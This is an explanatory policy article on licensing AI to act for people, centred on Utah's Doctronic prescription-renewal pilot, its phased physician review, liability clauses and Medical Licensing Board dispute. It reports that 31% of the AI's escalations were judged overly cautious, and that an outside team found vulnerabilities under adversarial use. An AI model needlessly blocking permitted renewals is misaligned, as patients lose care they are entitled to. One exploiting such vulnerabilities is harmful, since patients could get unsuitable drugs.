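# Licensing AI systems to take consequential actions on people's behalf

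## What it means to license the delegation of an action to software

Most legal systems reserve some actions for people who hold a permission. Only certain clinicians may renew a prescription, only certain lawyers may conduct a lawsuit for somebody else, and people must pass a test before driving on public roads. These actions are consequential, meaning that they change a person's health, money, legal position or safety and are hard to undo. Software can now perform some of them, and governments have started to allow it. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, reports that Utah allows an AI system to renew certain existing prescriptions without a clinician's involvement in real time. A government that allows this must decide who may delegate the action, how closely humans must watch the software, and who pays when it makes a mistake.

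Delegation means having another person or a system perform an action within stated limits, and the delegate is that person or system. A licence is a permission that a public authority grants in advance and without which the action is unlawful. Authorisation is broader and covers any grant of authority to act, whether from a regulator, an employer or a user. The licence holder is the person or company that receives the licence and against which the authority can enforce it. Licence conditions are the requirements the holder must meet to keep the licence. A common condition is a scope limit, which lists the actions, cases or amounts the delegate may handle. An accountable person is a human or company that others can sue, and that the state can fine, discipline or bar, for what the delegate does.

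### A nurse and an assistant

Nursing has some of the clearest rules on delegation between people. In the United States, the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), published jointly by the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, allow a nurse to delegate a specific procedure to an assistant, such as a nursing aide, but never clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decisions. The patient must be stable. The employer trains the assistant in that procedure, tests their competence, keeps the result on file and retests them periodically. The nurse gives instructions for the particular patient, stays available, and follows up afterwards with both the assistant and the patient. The nurse keeps overall accountability for the patient, while the assistant is responsible for the task.

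The same guidelines also give the assistant duties. An assistant must expressly accept the task, and must decline it if their training was inadequate or if they have had too little recent practice to do it safely. They may not alter the procedure without consulting the nurse or pass it on to anyone else, and they must report a change in the patient's condition. After a bad result, the nurse in charge of delegation can order more training or bar that assistant from the task.

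Texas law sets out a similar arrangement for doctors. The Texas Occupations Code's *General Authority of Physician to Delegate* allows a physician to delegate a medical act to a "qualified and properly trained person" under supervision, provided that a reasonable and prudent physician would consider it suitable and that the person can do it safely. The physician "remains responsible" for the act. Under the Texas Administrative Code, the state's medical board can suspend or revoke the licence of a physician who supervises inadequately. Under the Occupations Code's *Performance of Delegated Act Not Practicing Without Medical License*, the person who performs the act is safe from a charge of practising medicine without a licence only if they did not know that the delegation was unlawful.

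So a good part of the protection comes from the assistant. The nurse cannot watch everything, and she relies on the assistant being a person who notices trouble, knows roughly what they are bad at, and wants to keep their job.

### The same task with software as the delegate

Some of this still applies when a program replaces the assistant. The hospital can still list the permitted tasks, the nurse can still check results, and both can still be sued. The hospital can also stop using the program, much as it could dismiss an assistant. But a program cannot accept a duty or fear losing its job. A developer can build in refusals and alerts, which may work well, but somebody has to test these features, and a court cannot hold the program to them.

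In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) asked whether the usual ways of controlling a human representative work on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. He sorted those ways into incentives (mostly before the work), monitoring (during it) and enforcement (after it), and found difficulties with each. Bonuses and fines work on self-interest, which software does not have by default. Giving it self-interest would be perverse because, as the philosopher Matthew Oliver pointed out in a passage Kolt quotes, a program that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it served. Monitoring takes a lot of resources when the system works faster than any human, and some of its decisions are hard to grade even afterwards. Losing a licence or a good reputation does not deter a program either, though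 it may well deter the company that sells it.

Kolt's most useful observation for licensing is that the worry with AI agents is often competence, whereas with human representatives it is typically motivation, as when a chief executive enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. An AI agent may meet a case unlike anything in its training data and handle it badly. Penalties do little about incompetence, so a test before the work starts might do more.

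Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that comparing AI agents to human workers is misleading because the agents are "fundamentally software". They think the law on human representatives should be read as a list of harms to prevent through engineering. They rely largely on the application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program sends requests to another. An employee with a $500 spending limit can still sign for $5,000 and face the consequences, but software cannot spend more than $500 if the payment API rejects anything above that amount. Desai and Riedl call this kind of control arguably stronger than the legal discipline of a human.

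Desai and Riedl seem right about limits that somebody can write down in advance. Their courier example shows a harder case. An employer tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and gives no other instructions. The assistant picks a $150 service over others at $100 and $75. The legal test is whether the assistant reasonably believed that the employer would want this, and the answer is probably yes. An interface can cap the price, but it cannot supply that judgement, and it is unclear what would count as a program's "reasonable belief". Besides using interfaces, Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents on the duty of loyalty and the avoidance of conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current computer science.

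### The legal status of software as a delegate

American law, at least for now, treats such a program as a tool. The standard summary of the common law on representatives is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which is not a statute, though courts often follow it. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Both must be persons, which under the definition that Kolt reproduces means an individual, an organisation, a government body or some other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. A program can do neither, so it cannot be an agent in this sense. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter, or principal drafter, wrote in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program is an instrumentality of the person who uses it, comparable to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

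An employer can escape liability when an employee goes off on a "frolic", the traditional word for a private venture outside the job. DeMott thinks a user has no such excuse when a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither the user nor the designer foresaw. But this doesn't make the user automatically liable. When a human employee is careless at work, the employer normally pays even if the employer did nothing wrong. A tool cannot be careless, so a victim who claims negligence has to show that someone who built, chose or supervised it was. That may be difficult because, as Artzt and deVadoss note in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, the harm in these systems rarely comes from one defective step, and more often comes from poor data, excessive authority and weak oversight acting together.

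Contract law reached the same view of software earlier. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the American states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew of it, on the reasoning that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the act and suggests that purchases by today's AI agents can be valid on this basis.

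In their comments, the drafters describe the electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own" and say that the person using it is generally responsible for its results. In 1999 they also foresaw that AI might one day let such programs act autonomously, "and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. As an early safeguard, the Act sometimes lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a machine undo the transaction, but only if the machine offered no way to prevent or correct the error. This gives the machine's owner a reason to add a confirmation screen. However, the Act does not license software to act. It makes contracts by machine enforceable and leaves other law alone, so a program that may bind its owner to a purchase does not gain the right to prescribe a drug.

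The best-known case about software as a delegate is a Canadian dispute over a very small sum. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed a last-minute flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot advised that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after travelling, as Hong and Foster recount in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*. Moffatt paid full price and then applied, but the airline refused because it did not allow retroactive applications. According to Business Law Today, it conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

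Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. Low (2024) quoted this passage in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, and thought that the tribunal's conclusion "must be correct". The tribunal awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, as Mondaq reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*.

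People sometimes rely too heavily on *Moffatt*. Steve Hedley, who had opened the discussion that Low joined, described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It also concerned a chatbot's wrong statement, not an action the chatbot had taken for someone. Still, the tribunal reasoned, as DeMott does, that a company cannot shift the blame to its software.

An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argued instead for treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents, so that users and third parties could rely on the well-developed law of representation. Kolt mentions a related idea, which would make programs legal persons with their own assets from which to pay damages. Victims could then sue the program, but this would help them only if someone had given it enough money to pay. The law could instead demand that money directly from the company.

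### Four kinds of permission

A hospital illustrates four kinds of permission that arguments about AI often confuse. The blood-glucose meter went through product approval, in which a regulator examines a design for stated uses before the manufacturer may sell it. The nurse holds a practitioner licence, which covers a whole field of work and depends on personal training and conduct. The hospital holds an operator licence, which means the state has examined the organisation, including its staff and procedures, and can shut it down. The fourth kind is a user's own grant of authority, as when a patient asks a neighbour to collect tablets from the pharmacy. This needs no official approval, but it cannot replace a licence, so the patient may not authorise the neighbour to write the prescription.

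AI systems fit awkwardly into product approval and practitioner licensing. Product approval works best for a device with a narrow, settled purpose. Practitioner licences are designed for humans, and Quarles observes that most state medical and pharmacy laws assume a human practitioner. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. Licensing the operator has the advantage that the company is already a legal person that can be held accountable. A user's grant of permission requires the least administration, but it leaves nearly all the checking to the user.

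### Why a state might require permission in advance

The law usually lets people act and punishes them afterwards if they do harm. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, whom Kolt cites, compared this to punishing bank robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. It is cheaper than checking everyone in advance, and for most software it is probably enough. It worked tolerably well in *Moffatt* because money could make up for the loss, Moffatt found out about it when the airline refused the refund, and the airline could easily afford to pay.

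Lawsuits are much less effective when any of those facts is missing. Money cannot restore a kidney lost to the wrong drug. Artzt and deVadoss warn that AI can make irreversible harm more likely where several systems work in sequence, since an early error can pass unchecked into later systems, which may act on it before any human reviews the chain. People also don't sue over injuries they don't know about. They hire professionals because they lack the skill themselves, so they are badly placed to judge the work. A client whose lawyer left out the winning argument may only ever know that the case failed. Some defendants cannot pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A start-up with $1 million in assets has little financial reason to worry about the difference between $10 million of harm and $100 million. Copying software makes this worse, because the same flaw can injure many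 customers before anyone spots it. A licensing authority can require tests, inspections and insurance before the software has any customers.

Requiring permission in advance delays services that would have helped people, and it burdens careful companies along with careless ones. A regulator can also test only the cases it has thought of, while Kolt's worry about competence concerns unfamiliar ones. So a licence is a poor substitute for liability, and the stronger proposals keep both. Artzt and deVadoss, for instance, want organisations to limit a system's authority beforehand and to state explicitly which party is responsible. The case for a licence looks good where harm is permanent, hidden or greater than the defendant could pay for, but weak for an agent that orders groceries.

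### Five questions for any regime

Regimes that let software act differ a great deal in vocabulary, and five questions make them comparable.

1. Who grants permission? It may be a regulator, a professional body, an employer or the user, and it matters whether the same party can take it back.
2. For which actions? The answer is the scope limit, including what happens to a case just outside it.
3. Under whose supervision? With prior approval, a human must approve each action before it takes effect. With retrospective review, humans check all or some actions afterwards. Escalation means that the system transfers a case to a human when a set trigger is met. Artzt and deVadoss add a test for all of these: the supervisor needs the information, authority and time to stop the harm.
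4. With which safeguards? Add-on safeguards are protections beyond supervision, such as insurance, logs, spending limits and a means of stopping the system.
5. Who answers for harm? There should be an accountable person whom a victim can identify, and who has the money to pay.

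## AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah was the first American state to let an AI system take part in deciding whether to renew a prescription. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the scheme on 6 January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the terms in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the agreement was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 by Doctronic, the Office, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the rules on who may practise medicine.

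### A promise not to enforce

Utah allowed the software through regulatory mitigation rather than a license. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines regulatory mitigation as giving a company flexibility in how it satisfies a rule, or setting the rule aside for a limited time. The legislature created the Office in 2024 and gave it the power to make regulatory mitigation agreements. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement, and an agreement cannot change the rule itself. Before its agreement with Doctronic, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the Office made agreements with ElizaChat, whose mental-health app schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions.

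Clause 15 of the Doctronic agreement allows Doctronic to use its AI to authorise the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription. As long as the company keeps to the terms, the Division "will forgo any enforcement action" for unlawful conduct, which here mainly means practising without a licence. If Doctronic breaks the terms, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the Division can take enforcement action as usual. Either the Office or Doctronic can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic needs the Office's written consent to transfer the agreement to another company or mention it in advertising.

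In practice, this works much like an operator licence for one company and one task. But the Office says participants gain no licence or property right, so Doctronic's permission is less secure than that of a doctor, who would normally get a hearing before losing a licence.

Only the Division has promised anything, and Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reported that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the federal constraints that a state cannot alter, including the prescription requirement in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act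 and the FDA's jurisdiction over medical devices.

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of reporting by Politico, says that in January the FDA declined to comment and described the issue as outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, thought the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or might eventually decide that the technology needs its authorisation. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office, said that the state had taken care of its own side and that the FDA "is going to figure out what it's going to figure out". The agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. The pilot therefore has the state's consent, but it also depends on the FDA choosing not to act, and the FDA could later decide to intervene.

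### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a patient has taken the same blood-pressure drug for years and is about to run out. Before the software discusses the request, Doctronic must disclose that the patient is dealing with generative AI, explain exactly how it will use and share their data, and tell them how to complain to the Office. The patient must acknowledge these disclosures, then open a free account and prove their identity through an outside verification firm. The identity check also makes it harder for one person to use multiple accounts to collect extra supplies.

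Next the patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and matches the name on the label to the verified identity. If it can't do both, it refuses the request and gives the patient an email address for technical support. Otherwise it searches Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records, for anything more recent. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

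The software then takes a medical history centred on the drug. It confirms how the patient takes the drug and for what condition, and checks for allergies and for interactions with other medicines and supplements. Its questions also cover whether the drug is working, any side effects, current symptoms, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the drug requires. Most of these answers can only come from the patient, who may have forgotten a blood test or never learned the result.

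Once the patient's history is complete, the software applies clinical guidelines. It can approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days and send it to the patient's pharmacy, although early in the pilot a physician must approve it first. It escalates any case it doesn't approve, for reasons such as a request outside the guidelines, conflicting information or signs of a complication from the drug. The patient can also ask for a human physician at any point. Doctronic logs every decision, and a separate automated check uses a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to look for errors in every conversation.

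Each renewal is labeled as coming from an AI system when it reaches the pharmacist. A pharmacist who has doubts can refer it to one of Doctronic's Utah-licensed physicians, and the company must provide a direct way to do so. Once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, the pharmacist is the only human certain to see a renewal before the patient takes the drug. But the agreement does not provide for the pharmacist to see the conversation that led to the renewal. The patient pays $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

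### What the software may renew

The agreement limits the software to renewing prescriptions for 192 listed drugs. These include common long-term medicines such as atorvastatin for cholesterol, metformin for diabetes, levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and sertraline for depression, as well as milder products such as melatonin and vitamin E. The list excludes controlled substances, which are legally restricted because of their potential for abuse. The software may not start a prescription or change a dose. A patient may renew each drug only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician, but the agreement does not give the number.

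The pilot's signed drug list has no opioid painkillers, but it includes ibuprofen, naproxen, ketorolac and a headache remedy containing the barbiturate butalbital. Becker's Hospital Review was therefore too broad in reporting that the pilot excludes pain management drugs.

Desai and Riedl think software can obey certain kinds of limits better than people do, and a list of drugs is one such limit. Determined users may still get round other controls. An outside team tried to break Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page about the pilot. The Office thought the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users, and pointed to hard stops that prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

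The list helps much less when a permitted drug has become unsuitable for an ordinary patient. Metformin is a routine renewal for most people with diabetes, but it may be a poor choice for someone whose kidneys have begun to fail. A list of drugs can't distinguish between these patients, so the software has to do so through the questions it asks.

### From approving every case to spot checks

The agreement loosens supervision in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends out renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

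Under the signed agreement, physicians review prescriptions for the first 250 patients altogether, although Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that they would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The parties have since changed the rule, according to the Office's FAQ, and the Becker's description is now correct. Each group of medications moves to retrospective review separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move. The signed agreement does not mention this approval.

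Under the amendment, physicians would have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance if the Office's groups match the nine classes on the drug list. The checks would also cover the drugs that most need them. Only five drugs on the list prevent blood clots, and the stronger ones can cause dangerous bleeding. Under the original rule, these drugs could have moved to retrospective review after 250 patients, most of whom wanted statins or blood-pressure tablets. Even within one group, how much 250 cases can prove depends on how rare the dangerous errors are.

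A worse weakness is that the signed agreement sets no pass marks for the things it measures, which include the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human. The text therefore doesn't distinguish between physicians agreeing with the AI 70% of the time and 99% of the time. Some measures, such as the approval rate and the time from request to pharmacy, look better when the software approves requests more readily. Patients' health is not among the measures, although Doctronic must report any harm it learns of.

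The Office explains in its FAQ that a clinical AI tool usually has to agree with clinicians at a set numeric rate before its supervision is loosened, and that a tool that misses a benchmark does not advance. The Office may now hold Doctronic to such benchmarks, but its signed agreement with Doctronic does not include them.

The software patients use later may also differ from the software physicians checked. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, described this risk in the journal JAMA Health Forum as "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at first. Utah's agreement partly addresses this by barring Doctronic from offering services outside its proposal and requiring the Office's director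 to approve amendments to the proposal in writing. But Doctronic promises continuous improvement in the proposal, including feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, and the agreement doesn't require physicians to begin prior approval again after an update.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, but clause 15(D) removes much of that physician's responsibility for it. The Division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. In Texas, by contrast, a physician is responsible for a delegated medical act.

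That description fits a physician whose name goes on renewals they never see. A physician who reviews a case and carelessly approves it has done more than supply a name, so on a natural reading the clause does not protect them. The clause therefore covers more renewals as physicians review fewer of them. In the last phase, at least nine in ten renewals would carry the name of a physician who had not reviewed them and whom the Division has promised not to discipline for them. The Office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for the professionals in its pilots as "untouched". That is misleading, because physicians have much less reason to be careful when the regulator has promised not to enforce a standard.

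The clause is defensible because it would be odd to punish a physician for a decision that the state deliberately gave to software, and few physicians would agree to be named on those terms. Somebody else then has to take the physician's place, and the agreement gives this role to Doctronic. The company is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and must cover the state's losses from any claims. Patients keep every legal remedy they had before.

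The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, noted that Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office considered Doctronic to be "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure", and proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The Office now says in its FAQ that participants may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. By the time of the memorandum, however, the pilot had been running for months under terms that might have discouraged an injured patient from suing.

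Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that Doctronic had malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The signed agreement requires only that the company have the "financial resources" to operate responsibly. The Office now describes insurance as a condition of its agreements, but lets a company insure itself by paying claims from its own funds. This brings back the judgment-proof problem, since a start-up may not have enough money to pay those claims.

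Mello also criticized the contract for being unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone. Removing the disclaimers helps, but her criticism still has merit. If a patient claims negligence, the named physician can point out that they never saw the case, and the company can reply that it followed a protocol the state had accepted. A court might well reject the company's answer, and an insurance policy that judges the AI by a physician's standard would make the patient's claim easier, but the outcome is hard to know until somebody brings such a case. Mello now has a chance to press the issue as an adviser to the state, since the slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* list her among its advisers on AI in health care.

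### The first results

After five months the state released some figures, which TechTarget reported. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as a lab result. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and escalate the other 280. Physicians would question about 65 of the recommendations, and about 87 of the escalations would be unnecessary. The Office called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and said that it was not rushing to reduce it. The 65 recommendations that physicians would question deserve more attention. Physicians can catch all of them while they approve renewals in advance. With monthly spot checks, and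 assuming the same rate, about 60 would go to a pharmacy without a physician ever looking at them.

Many of those renewals would probably do no harm. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between physicians and the software above "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale of medical risk, according to the Office's page on the pilot. About three months after launch, the Office had received no report of a serious safety incident. The state reported in its slides for the Medical Licensing Board that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the best score any prescriber could get. Agreement would also be a rather blunt test, since physicians who differ on nearly one case in ten cannot all be right.

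The figures cannot show that the renewals were safe. Physicians judged each request on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient failed to mention a new kidney problem, the physician and the AI could agree on the wrong decision. A physician who sees the software's recommendation may also accept it too easily. The Office acknowledged in its May memorandum that the service's users may differ in unknown ways from other patients, and there is no comparison with people who renewed through a clinic. Doctronic supplied the data, though the state has since arranged for a third party to validate it.

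There is also little evidence of benefit yet. The Office scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. So far it has anecdotes about service in several languages, availability at any hour and more thorough medical histories.

Before the pilot, Doctronic's proposal cited a more favorable result from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although its diagnosis matched in only 81%. The study covered urgent care, not renewals, and Doctronic's co-founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, were among its authors. Oskowitz told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but nothing in the pilot's results supports such a claim.

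### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Board advises the Division on licensing physicians, but learned of the agreement only after it was made. The signers argued that a renewal involves "reassessment and clinical decision-making", because somebody has to adjust the dose, watch for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works.

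This challenges the basis of the pilot. Doctronic's proposal described renewals as "repetitive administrative tasks". If the Board is right, Utah has delegated the kind of clinical judgement that American nursing guidelines forbid a nurse to hand to an assistant. The proposal gives the Board some support, because in it Doctronic also promises a medical history that mirrors a physician's clinical decision-making, which a clerical task would not need. But Doctronic also points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so its description fits what many physicians do, though not what the Board thinks they ought to do.

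The Division and the Office refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. In a footnote, they reminded the Board that such letters may come only from public meetings.

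The reply was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April. But the Board's main objection was to software authorising renewals by itself, and the reply was, in effect, that this had not started yet. The disagreement will return when the Office wants to end prior approval for a group of drugs. By then the Board may have more influence, because it has set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the Office, and the state has asked the Board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

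### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic's software decides without the patient's full medical record. The Office conceded much of this in its May memorandum. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but a full record may also contain kidney and liver tests, blood-pressure readings, a new diagnosis or pregnancy, and a hospital note that the drug was stopped.

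The Office considered three options:

- **Require the record.** Doctronic could renew only after retrieving the patient's record from another provider, or after a free video appointment with one of its own clinicians.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend one of those two steps on the first or second visit and write down the reason if the patient declined. The renewal could still go ahead.
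- **Change nothing.**

The Office chose encouragement over a strict requirement, mainly because ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Many clinics process them in a queue with little individual review. A pharmacist in Utah may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The Office also worried that a strict requirement might exclude the people the service could help most, citing an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The memorandum cited another estimate that missed medication is associated with 125,000 American deaths a year.

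These are fair arguments, but the comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it looks, as the Office partly admitted. A pharmacist meets the patient face to face and may know their history, and past records are most informative for long-term illness. An emergency refill is also a stopgap, whereas Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days.

The Office's other main argument was that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, where the Office named blood tests relevant to metformin, statins and thyroid treatment, all of which are on the list. It also proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before renewing the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, and a recent blood test before renewing chlorthalidone, a diuretic. If those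 tests are necessary, renewing some of the permitted drugs does depend on the record.

The same memorandum proposed further limits on the riskier drugs. Doctronic would ask patients on those three clot-preventing drugs about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting medicines, and send any positive answer to a physician. These patients would also see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that. The software would no longer renew flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, or short, tapering courses of steroids such as prednisone.

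Some of these changes have been made. The Office's FAQ confirms that flecainide and the butalbital headache remedy have been removed. The state's slides also list improved requirements on health records and clearer procedures for certain drugs, but they don't specify what Doctronic must now do.

### Whether the pilot has moved on

When the Division and the Office answered the Board in April, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving each renewal. The May memorandum described the same arrangement. It is unclear whether any group of drugs has since moved to retrospective review.

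It is also unclear whether the state has extended the agreement, whose first 12 months ended in October 2026. The signed text allows one extension of up to 12 months, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before the first term ended. The Office's FAQ mentions up to two extensions and describes any continuation as the Office's decision. In early November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) noted that Utah "kept the program" after the Board's protest, which does not show whether the agreement was extended. Without an extension, the Division's promise lapses, and Doctronic would risk enforcement for practising without a licence if its software continued to authorise renewals.

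### The later pilots

Utah has also made agreements with other companies, including Legion Health, whose AI also renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce presents these agreements as 12-month tests, not endorsements. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the Office announced three more clinical pilots on 5 October 2026, along with broader agreements under which Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health will test AI tools and report back.

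August AI, one of the three new participants, will renew prescriptions for non-controlled drugs for adults in stable health. Its software follows much the same steps as Doctronic's and also screens for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight. Expect Fitness has permission for its software to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic-floor problems and draft exercise plans for them, which physical therapists will check at first.

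Nolla Health's acne pilot is a bigger step, because no doctor has made the original decision to prescribe. A patient scans their face with an app and answers questions about their medical history. The software scores how severe the acne is and picks a treatment from eight topical medicines. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, and then check at least 10% each month, HealthDay reports. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, said the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that AI practising medicine on its own should meet the same very high standards as humans, and he doubted that it could.

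Nolla's task is more ambitious than Doctronic's, but its drugs are safer and its conditions are tighter. It was the first company to meet the Medical Licensing Board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Nolla's sets pass marks. To advance, the AI's prescriptions must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss a single case in which the patient should not have the drug. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall short if the two pilots measure agreement the same way.

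## Proposals to license clinical AI as a practitioner

Each of Utah's agreements covers particular organisations for a limited time. Several American proposals would instead create a standing licence that any clinical AI system could earn, much as a doctor does. Three are detailed enough to compare. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) sets out one. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published another in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. The third, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), is a complete bill for states to copy. The Institute, a think tank, revised it in August.

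All three start from the view that the existing federal rules do not suit the newer systems. The FDA reviews clinical AI as medical-device software and has cleared more than 1,000 tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lung lesions. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) explains why Bressman and his co-authors think this approach fails for generative AI, which composes its own answers. A device review examines a fixed algorithm once, but developers keep updating these models. A device's label states its use, but nobody can list in advance every use of a model that can read a scan, set a dose and counsel a patient. Device rules are also designed for a single manufacturer, whereas one company may build the underlying model and another may adapt it.

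Many products also avoid review altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that only supports a clinician's decision, and companies now classify nearly all AI platforms that way, according to Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), a repost of a Medscape article.

### The nurse practitioner as a precedent

A nurse practitioner is a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose, treat and prescribe. American states differ on how much a doctor must be involved. Massachusetts lets nurse practitioners work independently. Arkansas requires a written agreement with a collaborating doctor, which covers what the nurse may do and prescribe and how the doctor will check the nurse's work. In Florida, the nurse works under a supervisory protocol, and the doctor delegates the authority to practise.

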